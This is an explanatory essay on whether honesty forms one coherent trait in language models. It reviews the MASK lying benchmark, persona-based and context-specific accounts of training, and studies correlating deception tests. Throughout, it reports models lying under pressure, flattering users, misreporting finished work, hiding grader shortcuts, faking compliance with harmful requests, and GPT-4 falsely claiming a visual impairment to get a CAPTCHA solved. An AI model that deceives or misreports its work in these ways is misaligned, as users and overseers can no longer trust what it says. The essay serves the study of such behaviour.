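# Whether honesty is a single coherent trait in language models

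## What it would mean for honesty to be one trait

A large language model is a program that learns to predict what comes next in a vast body of text. Developers then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Models sometimes produce falsehoods that do not look like mistakes. Some endorse a user's wrong opinion, and some report finishing work they never did. In its documentation for GPT-4, OpenAI described a case in which the model falsely told a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit that it had a visual impairment, so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA for it (a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out).

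A trait is a lasting disposition that appears in many different situations. Researchers call many behaviours in language models "dishonesty", but whether these reflect a single trait is an empirical question. If honesty is one trait, a developer who finds a model truthful about its own mistakes has some reason to trust its summary of a contract. Otherwise, each kind of dishonesty needs its own test and probably its own remedy.

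### Errors, lies and flattery

Honesty here means not asserting what one believes to be false, and not trying in any other way to make someone believe it. Accuracy is whether what a model says or believes is correct, so a model can be honest and wrong. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that the receiver take it as true. Lying is narrower than dishonesty, because a speaker can mislead without stating a falsehood, for example by leaving out an awkward fact.

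Suppose a model falsely tells a user that strong clinical evidence supports a supplement as a treatment for anxiety. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) uses this case to show that the same sentence could have different causes, so the sentence alone reveals little about why the model produced it. The model may lack good information and produce something that only sounds plausible, which is an error. It may have learned that the evidence is mixed or negative but still agree with a user who seems to believe in the supplement, because its training rewarded agreement. Researchers call this kind of flattery "sycophancy". Or it may have a goal that the user's false belief serves, such as keeping the user engaged, in which case the answer is a lie in the full sense.

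By the definition above, the flattering answer is also dishonest if the model believes the contrary. This is hard to check, because training may have produced the agreement so directly that no contrary belief plays a part in it. Shi and colleagues avoid the difficulty by defining deception as output that systematically induces or maintains false beliefs, whatever process produces it. That definition suits their catalogue of the ways models mislead people, but it is too broad for deciding whether honesty is one trait. A model that knew very little would mislead people on every subject, and its bad scores would reflect ignorance rather than dishonesty.

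Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks (standardised tests for models). All of them test for fabricated content, but only nine test for omission, and three touch on statements that are true but misleading. Most of what researchers can say about honesty as a trait therefore concerns outright false statements, which are only part of what the definition covers.

Much of a model's behaviour in these matters comes from training that follows its initial training on text. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a small, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The pull towards agreement in the supplement case comes from a version of RL that relies on human ratings. A model can also act out a persona, a character with its own typical behaviour, such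 as a press officer or an eager sales assistant. Because experiments generate thousands of answers, researchers usually use an LLM judge, a language model that scores the answers of other models.

### How MASK measures honesty

To distinguish a lie from an error, an experimenter has to find out what the model believes. Ren and colleagues do this by asking the model about the same fact twice, once with a reason to lie and once without. They leave open whether models believe things the way people do. They define a model's belief as the answer it gives to a factual question when nothing pushes it towards a falsehood, as long as that answer agrees with its answers to related questions.

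Their benchmark, MASK, has 1,500 examples, of which 1,000 are public. Each turns on a proposition with a checkable answer, for instance that the US poverty rate in 2020 was or was not above 5% (it was 11.4%). Human contributors wrote a pressure prompt for each example, that is, a prompt that gives the model a reason to say something it believes to be false. To invent one for the poverty case, the prompt might ask for a speech on behalf of an official who has staked his career on having ended poverty. The test then runs as follows:

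1. The experimenters give the model the pressure prompt and record its statement, S.
2. They ask about the proposition neutrally, three times over, and for yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions on related details. If the answers agree, they give the model's belief, B. If the answers conflict, the model counts as having no belief.
3. An LLM judge converts each answer into a value for the proposition, such as "above 5%", and a program compares the values. Where S differs from B, the model has lied. Where B differs from the facts, the model is inaccurate.

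Ren and colleagues excluded prompts that cite new evidence, because these might change the model's belief instead of tempting the model to contradict it. They also excluded obvious fiction and direct instructions to lie. The remaining prompts use six types of pressure. They push the model to deny a widely documented fact, give a user a false account of facts that its operator has supplied privately, stand by an earlier falsehood, make up statistics, continue a draft that already contains falsehoods, or write disinformation. The second type doesn't use the neutral questions, because the facts are already in the prompt.

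Separating belief from statement matters for the results because, across the models tested, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training but honesty did not.

The honesty score is 1 − P(Lie), where P(Lie) is the share of all examples on which the model lies. Evasive answers and cases in which the model has no belief don't count as lies, so both raise the score. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model from Meta, lied in 13.1% of cases and was plainly honest in only 13.9%. It scored 86.9%, mostly because it evaded the question or had no belief. Ren and colleagues also report figures that exclude the cases without a belief, which are more useful for comparing models of different sizes.

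P(Lie) describes how a model behaves under pressure from prompts that the designers chose to draw out lies, so it does not estimate how often the model lies in ordinary use. The automated scoring is decent but imperfect. Its final verdicts agreed with the researchers' hand labels 86.4% of the time on a set of 150 examples.

Intent is a harder problem, because the definition of lying requires it but MASK does not test for it. Ren and colleagues instead chose scenarios, such as grant proposals and press statements, in which a false answer could plausibly deceive somebody. A model that drafts a false press statement on request may be deceiving the public or playing the part of a press officer, and MASK scores both the same way. As a partial check, Ren and colleagues followed each of GPT-4o's answers to the pressure prompts with a question meant to draw it out of its persona, asking in effect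 whether it stood by what it had said. Its replies matched MASK's labels in 83.6% of cases, and Ren and colleagues note that in some of the rest the model may have stayed in character. This is good evidence that MASK finds statements the model will disown, but weaker evidence that the model meant anyone to believe them.

### Four claims under one name

With a measure of lying in hand, "honesty is one trait" can still mean at least four different things:

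1. **Rank order.** Models that lie less than other models on one test also lie less than others on the next.
2. **Consistency.** One model behaves alike across situations, lying about as often under one kind of pressure as under another.
3. **Spillover.** Changing one form of honesty in a model, by training or by prompting, changes the other forms in the same direction.
4. **Shared machinery.** Different lies depend on the same processes inside the model.

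Each of these requires a different kind of experiment. Studying rank order requires many models and the correlations between their scores. Factor analysis uses the same correlations to infer unobserved variables. Consistency can be studied in a single model, given enough different situations. Testing for spillover requires intervening on the model and measuring what else changes, and testing for shared machinery requires examining the model's internal activity.

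Consistency is closest to what people ordinarily mean by an honest character. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* describes someone who tells her friends the truth but regularly lies to her parents and teachers, and whom few would call honest. Consistency is easily confused with stability, which is weaker. The philosopher John Doris, whose account appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016), uses "consistency" for behaviour across widely varying situations and "stability" for behaviour over repeated trials of similar ones. The person in the example may be perfectly stable without being consistent, if she always tells her friends the truth and always lies to her teachers.

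Models can be unstable even when the prompt stays the same. In a variant of the MASK benchmark, Ren and colleagues ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a lie if the model lied in any of the runs. GPT-4o's lying rate rose from 44.5% to 63.0%. The two rates would have matched if the model had behaved the same way every time.

An invented example shows how far rank order and consistency can come apart. Three models take two tests, and these are their lie rates:

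| Model | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| X | 5% | 50% |
| Y | 10% | 60% |
| Z | 15% | 70% |

The rank order is perfectly kept. In fact each model's rate on test B is 40 points plus twice its rate on test A, so the correlation between the tests is exactly 1. Yet the situation matters enormously. One can write each of the six rates as a sum:

lie rate = overall average + model effect + test effect + remainder

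The two tests average 10% and 60%, while the models' averages range only from 27.5% to 42.5%. Measured by squared deviations from the overall average of 35%, about 94% of the variation in the table comes from the difference between the tests and under 6% from the differences between the models. The small remainder arises because the gaps between the models are wider on test B.

A correlation does not reflect the test effect, because it compares each model only with the other models on the same test. A researcher who computes correlations will therefore report a strong trait here, while one who compares the two columns will report that behavior depends almost entirely on the situation, and both will be right. Someone choosing between the three models could safely pick X based on test A, but X's 5% on that test would be off by a factor of ten as an estimate of its conduct under the conditions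 of test B.

Scores on two tests can also be negatively correlated when each model lies at almost the same rate on both. For example, if three models lied in 29, 30 and 31% of cases on test A and in 31, 30 and 29% on test B, the correlation between the tests would be −1.

Neither pattern shows whether spillover exists. If one company trains its model separately against flattery, invented statistics and false reports of finished work, and a rival trains against none of these, the first company's model will beat the rival's on all three tests. But fine-tuning that model to flatter might leave its reports on its own work as truthful as before, because the correlation came from the company's diligence, not from a link inside the model. Likewise, a model could lie at the same rate everywhere because of several unconnected habits that happen to be equally strong. Spillover can also exist without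 a consistent rank order. Training a model to admit its mistakes might make it more candid in general, even if released models rank differently on every test because their developers trained them differently.

A shared mechanism is just as weakly connected to the other claims. A model that contradicts what it believes presumably has to keep some record of what it believes, and every lie might draw on that record while separate triggers determine when the model lies. Lie rates on different tests could then be unrelated, and training that changed one trigger could leave the others alone. Conversely, a single round of fine-tuning can change several separate mechanisms if the examples happen to involve them all, so spillover can occur without a shared mechanism. The claims do support each other to some extent. If a shared mechanism also controlled the decision to lie, spillover would be likely,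 and models that differed mainly in that mechanism would probably rank in the same order across tests. Finding such a mechanism would be a reason to test the other claims, but it wouldn't prove them.

### The human precedent

Psychologists have debated for about a century how much people's behaviour depends on their traits and how much on the situation. Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave schoolchildren many different opportunities to deceive. *Studies in deceit* (Hartshorne, Maller and colleagues, 1928) reported low correlations between the tests, so knowing that a child had cheated in one setting helped little in predicting what the same child would do in another. Time magazine reported that when May tested 245 pupils at a Manhattan school, 3% cheated even under close watch, and the cheaters took their chance when the instructors left the room. Roger Burton reanalysed the 1928 data in 1963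 and found a modest general factor that could not be dismissed, though it was too weak to divide children into the honest and the dishonest. In the late 1960s and 1970s the "situationist" movement questioned whether personality traits existed at all, but by the 1980s many psychologists had moved away from it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Personality researchers have since added a factor named honesty-humility, which covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and a lack of greed. People who score higher on it cheat less in experiments, and *Who lies?* (Heck, Thielmann and colleagues, 2018) reanalysed 16 studies to estimate the size of this link. According to the University of Marburg's *New publication on the consistency of dishonest behavior in structurally comparable situations* (2024), Isabel Thielmann and three co-authors gave 1,916 people three chances to cheat, up to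 three years apart, and found strong consistency in most cases. In the Max Planck Society's *Once a Liar, always a Liar?*, Thielmann says her team's results differ from earlier ones because earlier researchers compared very different situations, while her team compared three that were alike in structure.

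## Why a model might have one honesty disposition, and why it might not

Two accounts of how training shapes a language model lead to different expectations about when it will lie. On the persona account, a model acts out a character, and a character who lies about one thing will probably lie about others. On the context-specific account, training rewards particular behaviours in particular circumstances, so a model can learn to flatter users without becoming more likely to hide its mistakes.

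### Characters learned from text

The persona account starts with pretraining, a model's initial training on text from many kinds of writer. A model predicts this text better if it can tell what kind of writer produced it, since a public health agency and a conspiracy website will finish a sentence about vaccines differently. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that truthful writers also resemble each other, for example in their formal style and in the facts they agree on. A model could then learn to recognise a truthful type of writer without anyone labelling the training text as true or false.

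To test this, Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca, an early chat model, on true answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. They then tested it on 164 other questions from the same set. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%, even though the facts in the training answers could not carry over to the new questions. Knowing that blood type has no effect on personality, for example, does not help answer a question about weather and climate. Training on false answers instead lowered the share to 10%. Training on two ordinary question-and-answer sets did not raise it, so the gain did not come from general practice at answering questions.

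The model may have carried over something simpler than a truthful character, such as a habit of answering "no". Joshi and colleagues point out that "no" is often the right answer on TruthfulQA because many of its questions contain a false assumption. On a second set of 83 misconceptions, the researchers rated 54% of answers as truthful before the training on true answers and 59% after it, a difference well within the margin of error. Training on false answers still lowered the share rated truthful to 31%. The experiment measured whether answers matched expert opinion, not what the model believed, so it bears more directly on accuracy than on honesty.

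A second experiment bears more directly on whether honesty is a single trait. Joshi and colleagues trained a very small model from scratch on arithmetic equations, each labelled with an invented author. Each of the four operators had a true meaning and a false one. If the true meaning was addition and the false one subtraction, an author using the false meaning would write that 3 and 2 make 1. In one version of the data, two authors nearly always used the true meanings and a third nearly always used the false ones. In the other, each author was truthful about only two of the four operators. Four more authors appeared in the training data with only three of the operators, and the researchers tested the model's predictions for them on the fourth.

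When the training data included some authors who were truthful on every operator, the model predicted that a new author with a truthful record would also be truthful on the fourth operator, and that one with an untruthful record would be untruthful. When every author was truthful on only some operators, no clear pattern appeared. The model even predicted falsehoods from the new author with the most truthful record, because the most similar author in the training data used the false meaning of the fourth operator. In this toy setting, truthfulness carried over to a new operator only when the training data included authors who were truthful on all of them.

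### Training as evidence about a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extend the idea to the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They work at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, and they credit earlier writers with the basic idea. The formal statement in *The persona selection model* amounts to four steps:

1. Pretraining teaches the model a wide range of characters, including real people, fictional ones and the AI systems that appear in stories.
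2. Developers then train the model on conversations between a user and an "Assistant". At first many different characters could fill that role, some of them helpful, some rude and some manipulative.
3. Each training example acts as evidence about who the Assistant is. Characters who would probably have given that answer gain weight, and the others lose it.
4. A spread of possible Assistants remains after training, and the text of each conversation shifts the weights again.

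A lie in the training examples is therefore evidence that the Assistant is the kind of character who lies. A developer who wants a model to keep its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) confidential could train it to reply that it cannot disclose the instructions, or that it has none. Both replies keep the secret, but the second is false, and Marks and colleagues predict that training a model to give it would produce a persona more willing to lie. The same reasoning could explain emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow training on a narrow set of bad examples.

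Marks and colleagues also give a reason to expect later training to select a character instead of building something new. After pretraining, the model can already imitate people who pursue goals in varied circumstances, and training tends to reuse existing mechanisms, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones to different purposes.

This account allows a model to lie at different rates in different contexts. *The persona selection model* explicitly does not claim that the Assistant is one coherent persona that stays the same across contexts. A pressure prompt that asks for an official's speech may elicit a very different persona from the one that answers a neutral question. The account makes a firmer prediction about what happens when training changes the weights.

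### When one lie predicts another

An example with invented numbers shows how the prediction works. Suppose that two characters could be the Assistant. The honest one has a weight of 0.9 and lies 5% of the time when tempted. The dishonest one has a weight of 0.1 and lies 80% of the time. Both behave alike in setting A, where the temptation is to flatter a user, and in setting B, where it is to misreport finished work. The expected rate of lying in either setting is

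0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 12.5%

Now a training example shows the Assistant lying in setting A. By Bayes' rule, the new weight of the dishonest character is its share of the lies that one would have expected:

(0.1 × 0.80) / 0.125 = 0.64

The honest character's weight falls to 0.36, and the expected rate of lying in setting B becomes

0.36 × 0.05 + 0.64 × 0.80 ≈ 53%

The rate in setting B has more than quadrupled, although the training example had nothing to do with setting B. Real training adjusts a model in small steps, so one example would shift it far less.

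A truthful answer in setting A has a smaller effect, because both characters sometimes tell the truth and the honest one, which already has more weight, nearly always does. It lowers the expected rate in setting B from 12.5% to about 7%, and more truthful answers cannot push it below the honest character's 5%. If a real model had similar weights, researchers would find it easier to make the model broadly dishonest than to make it noticeably more honest.

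The large jump depends on an assumption, which is that every liar in the example lies about everything. Suppose instead that there are three characters, one of whom lies only in setting A and elsewhere behaves like the honest one:

| Character | Weight before | Lies in A | Lies in B | Weight after one lie in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.85 | 5% | 5% | 0.26 |
| Dishonest | 0.05 | 80% | 80% | 0.25 |
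| Lies only in A | 0.10 | 80% | 5% | 0.49 |

After one lie in setting A, the expected rate of lying there rises from about 16% to 60%. In setting B it rises only from about 9% to 23%, because the specialised liar explains the lie as well as the general liar does and was twice as likely to begin with. Further lies in setting A can rule out the honest character but cannot distinguish between the two liars, so the rate in setting B levels off at 30%, whereas in the two-character example it would have climbed towards 80%.

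The persona account therefore predicts a single honesty disposition only if specialised liars are rare compared with general ones. This is far from obvious, since life and fiction are full of people who lie only in one role, such as tactful hosts and card players. *The persona selection model* raises the same difficulty when it discusses training an assistant to sound eager even with aggressive users. The model might infer that the Assistant is hiding its frustration and is more deceptive in general, "though hopefully this would only extend to white lies". For the deception to stay that limited, the model would have to infer the third character in the table.

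### How a model describes dishonest people

Asking a model to describe people can show which kinds of liars it has learned about. In *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations*, Mercer, Martin and Swatton (2025) had GPT-4 play 310 invented people, each with a short biography giving an age, occupation, hobbies and some facts about personality. Each simulated person rated itself on about 1,700 adjectives, using a nine-point scale. The design copied a 2004 study of 310 people that helped establish honesty-humility as a factor of human personality.

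Mercer and colleagues then used factor analysis to look for latent factors behind the ratings. In their six-factor solution, one factor grouped adjectives for dishonesty, and they labelled it accordingly. Its internal consistency was 0.94, measured by Cronbach's alpha, which shows how closely a set of ratings move together and has a maximum of 1. Three of the six factors were coherent by this measure. An adjective's loading shows how strongly its rating depends on a factor, and the highest loading was 0.91, compared with 0.66 in the human study.

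This is a finding about how GPT-4 describes people. GPT-4 alone produced all 310 sets of ratings, basing each on a biography, and none of the simulated people had an opportunity to lie. If it rates a crooked salesman high on one word for dishonesty, it will rate him high on the near-synonyms too, because it has learned how people use those words. An honest novelist could fill in the same forms and produce the same factor. Mercer and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which models with assigned personalities scored much as humans do on a questionnaire but did not make matching decisions in ethical dilemmas.

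The result gives some support to the first step of the persona account, since GPT-4 evidently has a concept of a generally dishonest person. The high loadings may mean that the characters a model can play are more uniform than real people. Mercer and colleagues regard the extra consistency as a limit on how well the agents imitate humans. If these characters also govern how a model acts, which the questionnaire did not test, specialised liars would be rarer among them than among the schoolchildren in Hartshorne and May's tests, and honesty would be more unified in models than in people.

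### Doubts about the persona account

Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account explains. They consider a strict version in which fine-tuning only changes the weights on characters that already exist, as in the arithmetic above, and judge it somewhat too strong because of evidence such as an experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave the model a message in which a user offers it two tasks, one harmless and one about poisoning a city's water, and tosses a coin to choose between them. The message stops just before the result, and the model has to continue it. It wrote the outcome that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, the model before assistant training typically gave each outcome about even odds. The missing words were part of the user's message, so the training had affected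 more than the Assistant's lines.

Marks and colleagues also describe a range of views about what else might drive behaviour, from one in which the underlying model has its own aims and only plays the Assistant to one in which it is a neutral simulator and only the characters have goals. An intermediate view is that training may create a simple mechanism for switching between characters. If developers trained a model to keep users engaged, such a mechanism might select whichever character the current user finds most engaging, even though no character aims to keep users engaged. Marks and colleagues did not find that their account became a worse guide to behaviour during 2025, when developers greatly expanded the later stages of training, but they think it could as that expansion continues.

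The training method may matter as well as the behaviour it teaches. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) found in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning had different side effects on other traits, which they treat as evidence against the strong form of the persona account.

### Separate rewards for separate habits

The context-specific account explains dishonest behaviour by what training happened to reward. According to research cited in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026), flattery can come from training on human ratings, since raters tend to favour agreeable answers. Bluffing could have a different cause, such as a test that gives marks for correct answers and none for "I don't know", which makes a guess worth trying. Hiding a shortcut could come from a grader that checks only whether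 a program passes its tests. A model that takes the shortcut and keeps quiet gets full marks, but it might lose some by mentioning the shortcut.

The rewards for agreement, bluffing and hiding shortcuts each depend on different people or programs and on a different kind of task. A developer could tell raters to stop favouring agreement without changing the incentives to bluff or hide shortcuts. A model trained this way could have all three habits at unrelated strengths, and calling it "dishonest" would summarise its behaviour without explaining it.

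Training for success at long tasks could also weaken a model's honesty in some situations but not others. In the comments on *The persona selection model*, a reader quotes a passage from *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario of how AI might develop. In the passage, such training gradually leads a model to stop counting a convenient turn of phrase as a lie, or to treat lying as acceptable when a task requires it. The passage is speculation, but it describes how a model could become less honest when honesty interferes with a task and remain honest otherwise.

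Flattery may not be part of the same trait as dishonesty. Shah and colleagues gave 13 small models 275 different characters to play, measured each character's agreeableness with a personality questionnaire, and then presented 4,950 prompts in which a user voices an opinion and invites agreement. In nine of the models, more agreeable characters agreed more often, with a correlation as high as 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B. In the largest model tested, the correlation was −0.48. The measure is rough, since the researchers classified replies mainly by keywords, and agreeing with an opinion doesn't require saying anything one believes to be false. Still, the result complicates both accounts. The character a model plays affects how much it flatters, as the persona account would suggest, but the trait responsible appears to be agreeableness, so a character that flatters users might still never falsify a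 test result.

### What each account predicts

The persona account could fit almost any result if its supporters had enough freedom to choose the characters. A commenter on *The persona selection model* raised this objection about emergent misalignment, arguing that most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious, so the account could also have explained a model that stayed well behaved after training on such code. One of the post's authors replied that the vulnerabilities in the training examples look deliberate, and that he would not have counted the opposite result in the account's favour. The same problem arises with honesty. If training a model to flatter also made it misreport its work, a supporter could say that flatterers are liars, and if it did not, that flatterers are merely kind.

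The table below avoids this by comparing a persona account, in which most liars lie across many kinds of situations, with a context-specific account, in which each habit has its own cause.

| Kind of evidence | Persona account, with few specialised liars | Context-specific account |
|---|---|---|
| Correlations | Models that lie less on one test lie less on most others, including tests that look quite different. | Correlations are weak, except between tests that resemble each other or that developers train for together. |
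| Training | Teaching a model one kind of lie increases other kinds, and teaching it one kind of honesty reduces them. | Most of the change stays close to the situations in the training examples. |
| Internals | Different lies involve a common representation of the speaker's character, much of it already present after pretraining. | Different lies have different triggers, and a probe (a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity) trained on one kind often misses the others. |

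Training experiments separate the two accounts best, because correlations between finished models also reflect how careful each developer was. But a small spillover from training in one setting to behaviour in another would be hard to assign to either account. It could come from a mixture of characters, since in the worked example a lie in one setting somewhat raised the expected rate of lying in the other, even when specialised liars outnumbered general ones. It could also come from separate habits whose triggers partly overlap.

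Another test is to vary whether the user requested the lies in the training data. Marks and colleagues compare a child praised for bullying, who learns to be a bully, with a child praised for playing a bully on stage, who learns to act. On the persona account, training on requested lies should cause less dishonesty in other situations than training on the same lies told unasked, because a requested lie reveals little about the speaker's character. But the context-specific account is also consistent with that result, because a model might simply learn to lie when asked. To tell the accounts apart, an experimenter would need to train on lies that nobody requested and then measure lies of a very different kind.

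A model could also deceive people without any of its characters lying, which complicates studies of internals. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn a version of Alice who pretends not to know, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know the answer, so he isn't lying, but the user gets the same false impression. A test like MASK, which asks about the facts neutrally, would probably trigger the same switch and record the model as having no belief to contradict. One commenter on *The persona selection model* suggested training a probe on ordinary deception by the Assistant and checking whether it also detects this kind of switch.

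## Do models that are honest on one test tend to be honest on another?

The rank-order claim is that models which lie less than others on one test also lie less on another. It is the easiest of the four claims to check against published scores, but researchers have published few direct comparisons between tests of dishonesty. Two of these compare MASK, the benchmark of lying under pressure, with another measure of deception, and both found weak correlations that could easily have arisen by chance. But one study had nine models and the other twelve, which is too few to determine whether the tests measure one trait or two.

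### Fake answers to harmful requests

A model asked for a dangerous recipe can refuse, comply, or pretend to comply by writing instructions that do not work. Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, describe how the model QwQ-32B explained how to make two chemicals that do not exist.

Panfilov and colleagues measured how readily more than 80 models fake compliance with harmful requests. They told each model to give up exactly one of three values when answering. It could refuse and be unhelpful, comply and do harm, or fake compliance and be dishonest. The prompt gave balanced arguments and a worked example for each option. The model then wrote out its reasoning, chose an option and answered. A model's faking rate is the share of requests for which it chose to fake compliance. These rates differed widely, even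 between closely related models. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, Qwen3-32B had a faking rate of 19.4%, while Qwen3-4B never faked compliance.

Across the nine models that also had MASK scores, the correlation between the faking rate and the MASK lying rate was −0.27, so the models that lied more under pressure faked slightly less, if anything. A correlation at least this far from zero would turn up about half the time if the two rates were unrelated (p = 0.49). Panfilov and colleagues suggest that faking reflects a dishonesty trait distinct from the one MASK measures.

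Nine models cannot support that conclusion. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true correlations that fit the data reasonably well. The usual way to calculate it is to convert the correlation r to a scale on which its error is roughly normal, find the interval there and convert back:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)] = −0.277

standard error = 1 / √(9 − 3) = 0.408

−0.277 ± 1.96 × 0.408 = −1.077 to 0.523

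On the original scale, this range is −0.79 to 0.48, so the result does not rule out a true correlation of 0.4, which would be decent evidence of something shared. Even if the true correlation were 0.5, a study of nine models would find a statistically significant result only about a quarter of the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 29 models.

The real uncertainty is probably greater, because five of the nine models are from the Qwen series. Models from one series tend to share training data and methods, so they give less information than the same number of unrelated models.

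The two tests may also correlate weakly for reasons that have little to do with how many honesty traits exist. A model that doesn't lie on MASK usually tells the truth or dodges the question, while a model that doesn't fake on the faking test nearly always refuses. A model trained to refuse harmful requests will therefore have a faking rate close to zero, even if it readily writes false press statements. Faking also protects people from harm, whereas a MASK lie typically serves whoever wrote the prompt, so a model that puts a high priority on preventing harm might fake more and lie less on MASK.

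### Winning as an impostor

Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Lies We Can See*, compared models' MASK scores with their success at a game of deception. They built a version of Among Us inside Minecraft for vision-language models, which take in images as well as text. Two of the eight players are secret impostors, who try to eliminate the six crewmates without being caught. The crewmates try to finish their tasks and vote the impostors out. Twelve models played 1,152 matches, with each model playing impostor in 96, and the researchers ran the public part of MASK on all twelve.

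If one trait governed both measures, honest models would make poor impostors, so honesty scores on MASK would correlate negatively with winning as an impostor. The correlation was −0.16 (p = 0.61), with a 95% interval from −0.67 to 0.45 by the method above. The faking study used lying rates instead of honesty scores, so the sign must be reversed to compare the two studies. The correlation between lying on MASK and winning as an impostor is then 0.16, with an interval from −0.45 to 0.67. This result is consistent with both a fairly strong common trait and no common trait.

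Ahn and colleagues also analysed the matches individually. Each extra 10 points of MASK honesty was associated with about 8% lower odds of winning as impostor, but the interval ran from 20% lower to 6% higher. The 1,152 matches involve only twelve models, so they add less evidence than they appear to. Ahn and colleagues present the whole comparison as exploratory and do not claim a link.

Even in a larger study of this kind, winning would show how well a model deceives when the rules assign it that role, not how willing it is to deceive when it has a choice. Much of the skill needed to win also isn't specific to deception. Models that won more often as impostors also won more often as crewmates (r = 0.71), who have no need to lie. Both roles reward navigation, planning and following a discussion.

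Win rates can also change for reasons with no obvious connection to honesty. When Ahn and colleagues made GPT-5 mini reason for longer before acting, its impostor win rate fell from 58% to 21%. It kept delaying its attacks until no witness was near, which gave the crewmates time to finish their tasks. In a closer analysis of six models, those with a higher share of outright falsehoods among their deceptive acts tended to win less often (r = −0.42). With only six models, this is only suggestive, but it is another reason to doubt that win rates reflect how much a model lies.

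The faking study shows the same gap between skill and willingness. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 almost never chose to fake an answer. Yet when Panfilov and colleagues instructed it to, eight automated judges of harmful content gave its fake answers an average score of 0.95 out of 1, among the highest of any model. A test of skill would therefore rank Kimi K2 among the most deceptive models, even though it was among the least willing to deceive.

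### Noise and format

A weak correlation may also mean that the tests themselves are poor. Random error makes two sets of scores look less related than they are, by an amount that depends on each test's reliability. Reliability is the share of the differences between models that reflects real differences instead of chance, and it runs from 0 to 1. The relation is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

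If two tests have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7 and the true correlation between what they measure is 0.6, researchers should expect to observe a correlation of about 0.39. To estimate the true correlation, they divide the observed one by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities.

Some faking rates were very noisy. One version of the model Tülu 70B averaged 7.2% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 10.4 percentage points. Correcting for this noise cannot make the correlation of −0.27 positive, because the correction divides it by a number below 1, which moves it further from zero. But the noise does make the result less informative. If both tests had a reliability of 0.7, the corrected interval's upper limit would rise from 0.48 to 0.69, and its lower limit would fall below −1, the lowest value a correlation can have.

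The formula covers only random error. A test's format can also affect scores consistently, for example if some models handle multiple-choice questions better than open ones. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) looked for such effects in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks and comparing the rankings. Benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. In some cases, benchmarks that shared a format, such as the way answers were scored, agreed more closely than benchmarks that shared a concept.

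Differences in test format limit what can be inferred from the comparisons with MASK. The faking test gives models a choice of three strategies, the game takes place in a simulated world, and MASK compares written answers. Even if one disposition influenced all three, these differences would probably weaken the correlations. Desai and colleagues point out that a weak correlation could mean that one of the tests is invalid, or that both are valid measures of different things that share a name.

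In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske published a design for separating these possibilities, in which researchers measure each of several traits by each of several methods. For honesty, they could measure both lying and flattery with multiple-choice questions and then again with open-ended ones. Two measures of lying in different formats should agree more closely than a measure of lying and a measure of flattery in the same format. If they do not, the scores depend more on the format than on the behaviour.

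### General capability

Two honesty tests can also correlate because both depend on how capable a model is. If capability is the only thing that connects them, then

correlation between A and B = (correlation of A with capability) × (correlation of B with capability)

Two tests that each correlate 0.7 with capability would therefore correlate 0.49 with each other, even if no honesty trait existed.

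Scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, at first fell as models grew, because larger models repeated more misconceptions. According to Ren and colleagues, still larger models then reversed the trend, and developers often presented good results on such tests as evidence of honesty when they mostly reflected knowledge. In an earlier paper from 2024, Richard Ren and others found that model rankings on many safety benchmarks closely followed a general capability score. Similarly, Desai and colleagues report that BBQ, a test of social bias, ranked models more like tests of reasoning than like other tests of bias.

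MASK avoids this problem by scoring accuracy and honesty separately. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. If training compute were the only link between accuracy and honesty, the two would correlate at about 0.87 × −0.60, or −0.52. A test meant to measure honesty that actually measured knowledge would then appear to contradict MASK, and a researcher might mistake the disagreement for evidence of two honesty traits.

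The opposite mistake is also possible, because capability can hide a real connection. Suppose that scores on one honesty test rise with capability (a correlation of 0.6), scores on another fall with it (−0.6), and the two tests have no correlation with each other. A partial correlation estimates how closely the tests would agree among equally capable models:

(r_AB − r_AC × r_BC) / √[(1 − r_AC²)(1 − r_BC²)] = (0 + 0.36) / 0.64 ≈ 0.56

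Here r_AB is the correlation between the tests, and r_AC and r_BC are their correlations with capability. Among equally capable models, those that did well on one test would usually do well on the other, even though the correlation across all models was zero.

In *SycoPhantasy* (2026), six small vision-language models scored fantasy characters, and the smaller models inflated their scores far more often than the larger ones. Six small models are too few to show that flattery generally falls with size. But if it does, and lying on MASK rises with training compute, a comparison of large and small models could show less flattery and more lying in the large ones, even if the two had a common source.

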